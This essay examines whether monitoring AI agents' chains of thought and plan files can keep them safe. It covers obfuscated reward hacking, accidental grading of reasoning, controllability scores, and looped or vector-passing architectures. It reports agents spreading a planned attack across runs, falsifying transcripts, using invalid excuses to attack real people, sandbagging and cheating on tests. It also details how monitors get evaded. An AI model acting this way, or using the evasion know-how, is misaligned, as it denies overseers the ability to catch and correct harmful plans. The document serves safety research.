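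An agent can also carry out a bad intention through steps that each look innocent. In principle, more steps give the monitor more chances to notice. If an agent needs twenty harmful steps and the monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each one, it will notice at least one of them 64% of the time. But this again assumes that the chances are independent, and a monitor that accepts a justification like "this format loads faster" the first time is likely to accept it the next nineteen times.

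To catch such a plan, someone has to compare steps from different weeks. The evaluations by Guan and colleagues don't test this, because each covers a single run of one agent. The plan to attack Hugging Face was spread over hundreds of runs. A monitor that saw only one run might find an agent helping a colleague with a small technical question.

Agents on long projects also develop their own vocabulary. In the July messages, "poisoned" described an agent that had seen a flag it wasn't supposed to have. METR's investigators first thought that PHASEONE meant a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They marked other passages whose meaning they never worked out. Agents that are only saving space could produce much the same shorthand as agents that are hiding something, so a monitor can't treat the shorthand as evidence of bad intent.

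The record itself may be wrong. The July agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found false entries, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. The billing agent writes and edits its own plan file, so the firm needs a second record of the agent's actions that the agent can't change.

Clear text can also contain bad arguments. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would find none in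 such reasoning, so it has to check whether the excuse is true. The billing agent could similarly write "these are only test records" before deleting live ones.

Finally, agents increasingly know that someone may be reading. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. An agent always knows that someone may read its plan file, which is another reason to keep the chain of thought as well.

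### Whether a safety case can depend on reading

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. It also concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

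OpenAI gives two reasons for continuing to use chain-of-thought monitoring. The first is that it adds a layer of protection to the model's own alignment, which the company says in the Astra system card has to be the main safeguard for a widely available model. The second is that its evidence suggests monitors still catch misbehaviour that takes long reasoning, as a large scheme would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers this monitoring valuable but fragile, and suggests that a developer might turn down a small gain in capability if the change would make the reasoning much harder to read.

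Jordan Taylor, who helped write AISI's reports, made a similar assessment in May 2026, speaking only for himself. He thought oversight was "pretty decent" because people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but he warned that current systems may be unusually easy to oversee. By December, his team had found many of the properties that weaken oversight.

Critics think OpenAI trusts its tests too much. Astra failed to hide long mathematical reasoning, which shows that it can't easily disguise what it is thinking about. But, as Korbak and colleagues warned, a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. For example, a detailed account of who edits the discount rules would serve both the billing job and a scheme to make the firm dependent on the agent. The monitor in OpenAI's test was also looking for a known kind of secret task, while the finance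 manager wouldn't know what kind to look for.

The critics also see a circular argument. Part of the system card's evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from reading its chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, finding little misbehaviour is weaker evidence that Astra rarely misbehaves. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported at Astra's release that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Sandbagging makes the problem worse, since a model that can underperform unnoticed could also underperform on tests of its ability to evade monitors.

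The first criticism limits what a safety case can claim but doesn't rule one out. The billing agent's text and a protected log of its actions can support the claim that the agent isn't carrying out an elaborate scheme of its own. Astra's results make that claim less certain than it was for earlier models, because the agent can now carry out longer schemes without writing them down. The same evidence gives little support to the claim that the agent won't take a harmful shortcut in a single step. To support that claim, the firm would have to limit what one step can do, for example by requiring the finance manager's approval before any change to live records.

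## How training moves reasoning out of the text

Premise 5 of the argument for externalized planning, that training leaves readable plans intact, can fail without anyone intending it. OpenAI did not intend to train a model that is hard to monitor, but Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

Suppose a developer trains the billing agent on thousands of simulated projects. In one, nine invoices still differ, and the agent writes that the automatic check looks only in the main folder, so it can move the nine elsewhere. The developer might penalise that sentence, penalise a final report that admits the move, penalise every token the agent writes, or reward the agent only for passing the check. Each of these can make the agent stop writing the sentence, but none reliably stops it from moving the invoices. A more capable model might spot the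 trick immediately and never need to write the sentence.

### Penalising the thought

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), tested what happens when developers penalise bad thoughts. Their agents, which were reasoning models, had to complete a partly written program and make all its tests pass. Another model monitored each agent's chain of thought, actions and final output. OpenAI reports that the agent discovered two ways to cheat during training that worked in nearly every environment, and that the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

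Because the monitor worked so well, Baker and colleagues made its verdict part of the reward. A little of this training produced agents that were more capable and cheated less. With more of it, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intention in the chain of thought. The researchers call this obfuscated reward hacking.

For example, suppose honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and the developer subtracts 0.7 from the reward whenever the monitor flags a thought.

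| What the agent does | Average reward for the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

At first the agent almost always writes about its cheating, so penalising the cheating it writes about pushes it toward honest work. Sooner or later it cheats without mentioning it and gets the highest reward, and training then strengthens that behaviour. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it only lowers the reward for open cheating.

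The agent can end up in the bottom row only if it can cheat without writing about it. Subverting a test may take only a step or two, but a long scheme is much harder to carry out without writing it down. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short tricks during a coding job, but weaker evidence about plans that take weeks. The danger of unwritten long plans still grows as models get better at reasoning silently and controlling what they write.

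Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought and accept some loss of performance. They call this loss a "monitorability tax", a phrase that Guan and colleagues later used with a different meaning.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought in RL, but it has accidentally broken it. An automated search of past training runs found that some graders, which are models that score an agent's work, had been able to read the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

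OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that accidentally saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes. OpenAI found that graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. As a further check, it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also graded the reasoning on purpose in other experiments, all but one of which affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

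Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added. The remaining concern was about rare sentences. Suppose the model says it wants power in 0.1% of the graded episodes, and the grader marks it down only then. This would happen in 15 of every million training episodes (the review gives ten times that figure, apparently because of a multiplication error). Penalties this rare wouldn't show up in the average rewards and might not change the monitorability score, but the model could still learn never to write such sentences.

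Whether so few episodes could teach the model this depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, even if seeing the reasoning changed only 1% of the affected grader's scores, the changed scores would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's experiments cover properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and nobody knows whether rare statements about goals would change at the same rate. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements.

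Even then, the reviewer expected the chain of thought to show when the model was trying to do damage. The finance manager could still read that the agent was moving the invoices, but the text might no longer state its aim. Developers would lose evidence about the model's aims, and later models trained on its output might also leave their aims out of the text.

OpenAI isn't the only developer to have made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second independent incident. Redwood is therefore more worried about developers' procedures than about any one model. It also thinks OpenAI's accident may matter less than other sources of unreliable reasoning,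 including training on earlier models' output and grading that doesn't cover the reasoning.

### Grading only the output

Training can change a model's chain of thought even when the grader never sees it. In standard RL, the score for an episode makes everything the model wrote in that episode more or less likely, including its private reasoning. Suppose a grader reads only the billing agent's final report and penalises "I moved nine invoices out of the folder". The agent is more likely to write that line when its reasoning discussed the move openly, so the penalty makes both the admission and the open reasoning less likely.

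Training a model on its reports can also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If a model learns to leave embarrassing facts out of its reports, it may start leaving them out of its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that researchers have seen grading of outputs affect the chain of thought, and considers it very plausible that this harms monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

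A rule against grading the reasoning protects a plan file even less, because the file is itself an output. A grader that checks the billing agent's work will probably read the file and may reward entries that look orderly and confident. Even if the grader ignores the file, rewarding the finished project reinforces whatever entries helped later calls succeed. This is how the loan agents that Farquhar and colleagues trained came to signal nationality through the tone of a summary. Developers who want agents to keep writing candid plans therefore have to protect the plan file separately from the chain of thought.

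### Pressure on length and reward for results

Developers pay for every token a model writes, so they have a reason to reward short reasoning. As long as the answer stays correct, a model can save tokens by leaving out the alternatives it rejected and the reasons for its choices, which are often what a reader needs most. Compressing reasoning can damage monitorability enough that researchers do it deliberately to create test models for experiments. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) damaged models this way and then tried to repair them.

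Rewarding only correct answers can make reasoning stranger instead of shorter. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments in which small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 were trained further on mathematics problems. The researchers varied the length limit, the penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing, and the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced models that were accurate but wrote nonsensical tokens in their reasoning.

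Such a reward scores clear reasoning and gibberish equally if they lead to the same answer. The gibberish may be harmless noise that the reward did not discourage, or it may carry information that only the model can use, and high accuracy is consistent with both. These experiments concern mathematics, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent's project plans would degrade in the same way.

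RL can also make reasoning more useful to a reader. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, across several model families and kinds of training data. The study defines monitorability as how faithfully and informatively the chain of thought reflects the model's computation. Monitorability sometimes rose early in training without being rewarded. The gain depended strongly on the training data, and both varied data and instruction-following examples were critical.

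The study links the gain partly to models reasoning in narrower, more predictable patterns. More monitorable models also attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but often attended less to their reasoning when answering. So the reasoning may predict the answer better because both follow the prompt more closely, even if the answer doesn't depend more on the reasoning. The manager could use such reasoning to predict the agent's actions, but might have less success changing those actions by editing the reasoning.

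Long projects seem poorly suited to producing this gain. Training with longer contexts could reduce it even when performance improved, and training on very hard tasks produced almost none. In tests, the finished models were also less monitorable on harder tasks.

### Whether a model can control what it writes

A model needs some control over its chain of thought to hide a plan that it still has to work out in text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain.

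Each of the more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning. The problems include academic questions, software repairs and tool use. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or solve a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

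OpenAI and researchers from several universities tested 13 models. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists eight from OpenAI and Anthropic and five with public weights, two of which also came from OpenAI. The models did badly at following instructions about their reasoning, even when they understood them. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 used the word "XOR" after being told not to, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. The same models followed instructions about their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

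Published accounts differ on the highest score for models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4%, while The Decoder gives 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's upper figure covers only "current" frontier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then, which may explain the difference. In both accounts, most models scored low, and they had much less control over their reasoning than over their answers.

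Among models with public weights, larger ones had somewhat more control, though the advantage levelled off with size. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. OpenAI also used software to search for prompts to increase control, but the gains mostly disappeared when the instruction changed, for example to a ban on spaces between words.

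In one test, the controllability score of a version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, fell by more than a factor of ten during RL on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It said it did not know why controllability was so low or whether this would last, and it began publishing the score for each new model as an early warning.

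### From 1.7% to 60.9%

The warning came within months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the scores from Astra's system card, which The Decoder's figures for earlier models extend backwards:

| Model | Length of the reasoning | CoT controllability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
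| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

Ten thousand characters of English is about 2,500 tokens. Since control falls as reasoning gets longer, the step from 0.3% to 1.7% may reflect shorter reasoning rather than a real change in the models. The last three rows are easier to compare because they use the same range of lengths. This matters especially for Astra, which tends to write less and would otherwise score higher for that reason alone. If Astra needs 1,000 tokens only for problems on which earlier models needed more, its problems in this range are harder, which usually lowers the score.

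Astra now controls its reasoning about as well as the models of early 2026 controlled their final answers. At this length, its reasoning looks more like text it can write to fit instructions than the working notes developers had hoped for, which a model couldn't easily rewrite for an audience.

Avoiding certain words when instructed is different from hiding a plan. A model can replace "chromosome" with "DNA strand" and lose nothing. To hide a scheme to control the discount rules, it would have to keep every incriminating step out of the text and still use the results of those steps. In AISI's tests, recent models had trouble leaving content out of very long reasoning, which offers some protection. But a plan file like the billing agent's is only about twenty lines long, and because it is output, it is easier for the model to control than its reasoning.

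OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, which describes the new model as better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### How each stage of training contributes

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warned that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training methods, data and scale. OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026 examined each of these factors separately. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

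The study measures two abilities that could make monitoring fail. No-CoT capability is the ability to solve a problem without writing out a chain of thought (CoT), and CoT controllability is the ability to disguise the reasoning in a written one. A developer has to watch both, because either ability alone could let a model hide its reasoning.

| Stage | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Better prediction of text raises no-CoT capability |
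| Architecture | Some changes raise no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can raise CoT controllability |

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that a recent architectural change lets OpenAI's models think for longer before producing each token of reasoning. Developers also train models on text written by earlier models, which is called model-generated data.

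The finding about RL is compatible with the apparently contradictory result for OLMo if the effect depends on what the training rewards. A mathematics grader doesn't reward reasoning in lowercase, so a model can lose any ability it had to reason that way. Commercial developers also train models on tasks with many instructions, and a model rewarded for following them may apply that skill to its reasoning too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found instruction data important, which makes this more plausible, though the study measured monitorability, not control. OLMo is also a small model, and its training probably covered far less than OpenAI's. No published experiment described here varies these factors one at a time, so this is the most likely explanation but not an established one.

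Training on model-generated data may also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. If a new model learns to reason from text that an earlier model wrote for readers, it may treat its own reasoning as something to present well. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggested that training on earlier chains of thought could teach a model that its reasoning "should look nice", even if those chains were honest. The commenter was unsure how much this matters, and guessed that it matters little if the training happens before RL.

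Accidental grading doesn't explain the rise well, because GPT-5.5, which didn't undergo it, scored 1.7%, while GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did, scored 0.3%. Later models could have inherited something from GPT-5.4's output, but these scores don't directly show that.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily intend to deceive, and in some of the tests the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor, according to Inc. Russia. No-CoT capability measures what a model could leave unwritten, but the model may still write out reasoning it doesn't need to. Still, a model that can evade a monitor may not do so in tests, so a rise in either ability is worth taking seriously before evasion appears there.

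### Better prediction and silent reasoning

The link to pretraining may be the hardest to avoid, because it comes from the main way in which developers make models more capable. They measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of *N* tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

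These steps look small, but the model already predicted the easy tokens well, and many of the remaining ones require it to work something out. For example, a report may list a dozen costs and then give the total without showing the addition. To predict the total, the model has to add the costs in its activations, because pretraining gives it no chance to write notes first. It can only improve on tokens like these by getting better at silent reasoning.

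*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how much the finished models trained from it can do without writing out their reasoning (their no-CoT capability). The post concludes that lower perplexity reliably increases this capability and that changes in architecture can increase it further. It recommends that every leading developer publish perplexity and no-CoT capability together, as OpenAI has done.

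A correlation of this kind can't show how much perplexity contributes by itself, because developers usually improve the data, the size of the model and its later training at the same time. Astra's case is especially unclear because it reportedly has a new architecture as well as better pretraining. Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers because their models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict.

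The timing is suggestive, though. In OpenAI's graph, base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason in text. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the years in which researchers came to rely on chains of thought may have been unusually favourable to them, because developers were getting better results mainly by having models write more. (There is some doubt about the graph, since OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, and Toby Ord has suggested that its shape could be an artefact of measurement.)

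None of this evidence measures planning for a project. No-CoT tests mostly use problems that have one correct answer and need no response from other people. Better prediction could still let the billing agent settle more of its schedule before it writes anything.

### Protecting or restoring the reasoning

The simplest protection is to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought and to check automatically that they don't. OpenAI built its detection system for this purpose. Graders that can't see the chain of thought can't directly reward a model for hiding a thought, but the effects of grading outputs, model-generated data and better pretraining remain.

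*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes making a model do less computation in each forward pass. After ordinary training, developers would teach the model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. With less computation available in its activations, the model might have to put more of its reasoning into words. The paper presents this as an expected benefit, and its authors were still looking for collaborators. The model could still use all its layers on difficult tokens, where it has the most to work out.

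A more developed approach rewards reasoning that tells a reader what the model will do. It rests on mutual information, here the amount that a chain of thought *C* reveals about the output *Y* to a reader who already knows the prompt *X*:

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the billing agent is equally likely to choose either of two file formats, a reader who sees only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always leaves the reader 90% sure of the choice, 0.47 bits remain, so it has supplied 0.53 bits.

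*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring is impossible if the mutual information between the reasoning and the output is zero, since the reasoning then reveals nothing about the output. But positive mutual information isn't enough, because a monitor may be unable to extract the information, as happened with the loan agents' summaries.

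Bakker and Anwar turned the measure into an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no labelled examples and no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. The training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. In models whose monitorability had not been reduced, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

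This is the best evidence here that developers can undo some of the damage, but it concerns how well the reasoning predicts the response that follows. A chain of thought can predict that the agent will choose its own format without showing why. The training also rewards information in any form, including a code that the model can use but people can't read. Monitors caught more, which suggests that no such code developed in these experiments, though much longer training could give a model more opportunity to develop one.

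Applying the method to a plan file would be even riskier. The file affects what later calls do, so the natural version would reward entries in week 4 for helping to predict actions in week 11. Similar pressure led the loan agents to develop their code, so a developer would need to test whether people could make the same predictions from the ordinary meaning of the words.

Pachocki has proposed limiting pretraining itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants developers to agree on thresholds, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects new capabilities to appear at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

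## Model designs that carry reasoning from step to step without text

Training can make a standard transformer write less about what it is doing, but the model still has to write something down if its reasoning takes many steps, because a result from a high layer can return to the first layer only as a token. Developers can remove this restriction by changing the architecture, which is another way premise 5 can fail.

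Suppose that in week 4 the billing agent notices, without writing it down, that obscuring the discount rules could make the firm dependent on it. A standard transformer would soon have to put the thought into words to develop it, but other designs could keep developing it without text for longer, in some cases for the rest of the project.

### Loops, vectors and memories

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a looped transformer with four layers that repeats its middle two. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model performs eight layers of computation with only four layers of weights. It then emits a token, as an ordinary eight-layer model would.

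Coconut, a method from Meta, replaces some of the written reasoning with continuous thoughts. Each thought is the last layer's vector, which returns to the first layer in place of a token. After a thousand such thoughts, the model has done a thousand forward passes of connected reasoning without writing anything. A related method, abstract chain of thought, gives the model extra tokens that people can see but can't read, because the tokens have no meaning in any human language.

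A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text and passes a vector along with it. In the version that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe, the input for each new token is

$$u_t=(W^H h_{t-1})\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here *h* is the top layer's output vector at the previous token, *e* is the vector for the new token, and the two *W*s are learned weights. The function σ turns each number from the token into a value between 0 and 1 that scales the matching number from the previous vector, so the token controls how much of that vector gets through.

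This channel can carry far more information than text. A token from Gemma 3 1B carries at most 18 bits, while the corresponding vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. With a model that has this channel, the finance manager would see a normal chain of thought about invoices while the vectors carried forward whatever else the model was working out. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) widens the channel further by also passing on the outputs of individual parts of the layers.

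An agent with unreadable memory saves activations between calls, as OpenAI's compaction may do, or changes its own weights as it works.

| Design | What passes on unread | Where the unread chain ends |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | The result of each loop | At the next token |
| Continuous thoughts | A vector in place of each token | When the model returns to text |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | A vector alongside each token | At the end of the call |
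| Unreadable memory | Activations or changed weights | When someone deletes the memory |

Only unreadable memory could carry a plan from week 4 to week 11 by itself. A full-bandwidth model that starts each call from a plan file loses its vectors when the call ends, so the file is still the only link between weeks. The scaffold can therefore keep that link readable even if the model's design doesn't. But during a long first call, the model could work out the whole schedule in its vectors and write down only the result. The manager would then have a list of steps but no reliable account of the reasons for them.

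### How much of the new path models use

Wang and colleagues trained full-bandwidth models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each token the model writes. The models matched or approached the performance of standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

Training such a model is harder than running it. A standard transformer can learn from all the tokens in a text at once, but if each token depends on the vector from the previous token, the model has to process them one at a time. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model two or three times. In each run after the first, every token receives the previous token's vector from the run before. Each extra run lets a result return to the first layer one more time.

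The vectors settled after about three runs, and further runs hardly changed them or the model's predictions. This suggests that these models make little use of long chains of unread reasoning. In three runs, a result can return to the first layer at most twice, so three runs couldn't have reproduced reasoning that depended on hundreds of returns.

That inference applies to predicting ordinary text, where long silent reasoning may seldom help. Reinforcement learning on long projects would strengthen any use of the vectors that led to success, including uses developers hadn't anticipated. Wang and colleagues did find that feedback often shortened written reasoning, but according to Raschka, who writes books on building language models, this effect disappeared after the models learned to follow instructions.

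The commercial case for feedback is also mixed. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared models with up to 778 million weights. At a fixed model size and with plenty of training text, feedback cut the computing power needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text by up to 48%. But each training token took 20% to 27% more computing power to process. According to their fitted formula, an ordinary model enlarged by the same proportion would do slightly better.

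But the larger model would cost more every time someone used it, so a developer with millions of customers might choose feedback even if it was a worse use of the training budget. Nobody has published such a comparison for models anywhere near Astra's size.

### Whether more loops pay

Huginn, a looped research model with 3.5 billion weights, has two layers at the start, four in the middle that it repeats, and two at the end. Its developers varied the number of loops during training around a mean of 32, and ran the finished model with up to 64. At 64 loops, each token goes through the equivalent of 260 layers. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming improved with more.

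Later models have used fewer loops. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Loopie, a larger model from July 2026 with 20 billion weights, makes two passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B also makes two, and its developers found that more passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

These choices suggest that most of the benefit comes from the second pass. Every loop also uses computing power, so a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between running more loops per token and generating more tokens. Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how many facts a model could store. Extra loops might help the billing agent work out which job must come first, but they wouldn't add to its knowledge of billing software.

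Estimates of how much computation looped models save vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, SMELT, in which both kinds of model had about the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. A saving of that size is enough to attract a large developer, but it gives little reason to use dozens of loops.

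Developers could still use more loops later. Adding layers means training a larger model, but a developer can change the number of loops in a finished one. Huginn worked with twice the average number of loops used in its training, although other looped models may not. A developer that found fifty loops useful on difficult problems could switch to them without changing anything the customer sees.

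### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the claim came from an anonymous source. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the July attack, said that if the report was accurate, this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

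Greenblatt was mainly worried that scaling up the technique could hide all or nearly all of a model's reasoning, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report that relays TechCrunch. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could end chain-of-thought monitoring by greatly increasing the number of loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, replied to OpenAI that others might go further even if it didn't. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

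Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

Astral Codex Ten explains why depth might be the right thing to look at. Suppose a harmful plot takes 1,000 layers of thinking. A model that has to write something every 100 layers will leave traces of the plot in its text, whether those are 100 separate layers or 50 layers used twice. On this view, a modest amount of looping is no worse than building a somewhat deeper model, which developers have done for years without much protest.

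The statement doesn't establish how deep Astra is, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers in GPT-4 or explained how it measures depth. The models it released between GPT-4 and Astra may also have been shallower than GPT-4, so Redwood researchers (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*) think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate that the depth of standard transformers doubles only every three to four years. Pachocki's figure also doesn't show whether OpenAI trained Astra to use more loops than it currently runs.

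Raschka doubted that the original report had understood the technique. In his first note on the subject, he called looping "a tiny architectural tweak" and pointed out that reusing layers doesn't suppress a chain of thought. He later judged it highly likely that Astra uses some looping, but credited most of its success to better training methods and data. He also noted that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and that few people consider Sol much less interpretable for that reason. A capable model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes, but a monitor still has less to read.

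News reports disagree about OpenAI's position. Kahn presents OpenAI's use of looping as fact and writes that the company said it had limited that use. Axios reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account and says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. Hashim points out that Pachocki never denied using recurrence.

| Claim about Astra | Status in the published record |
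|---|---|
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor | Reported in OpenAI's system card |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by Pachocki, with no outside check |
| It uses looping | Reported from an anonymous source |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | Not established |

### How a shared cache could remove the limit

A limit on loops per token works only if each new token starts again from the bottom, and the model's cache can break this condition. Normally each loop has its own place in the cache, so loop 1 at a new token can use only what loop 1 stored for earlier tokens. This takes a lot of memory, so Huginn's developers described an option that lets several loops share a place.

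If a model runs ten loops per token but has only five places to store results, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads from its usual place and gets the result from loop 6. The model can build on that result for another five loops and store the outcome where loop 1 of the following token will read it.

The chain now grows by about five loops with every token. After 1,000 tokens, the model could have done 5,000 loops of connected reasoning without ever running more than ten for a single token. The tokens could be harmless remarks about invoices. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* classifies this variant as a very large increase in unread depth, for the same reason.

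It is less clear whether such a cache performs well. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between the model's two passes, which halved its size, but the model did worse and they released the version with separate caches. Pachocki's figure rules out a shared cache in Astra if it describes the longest unread path through a whole chain of thought, but not if it describes the computation for one token.

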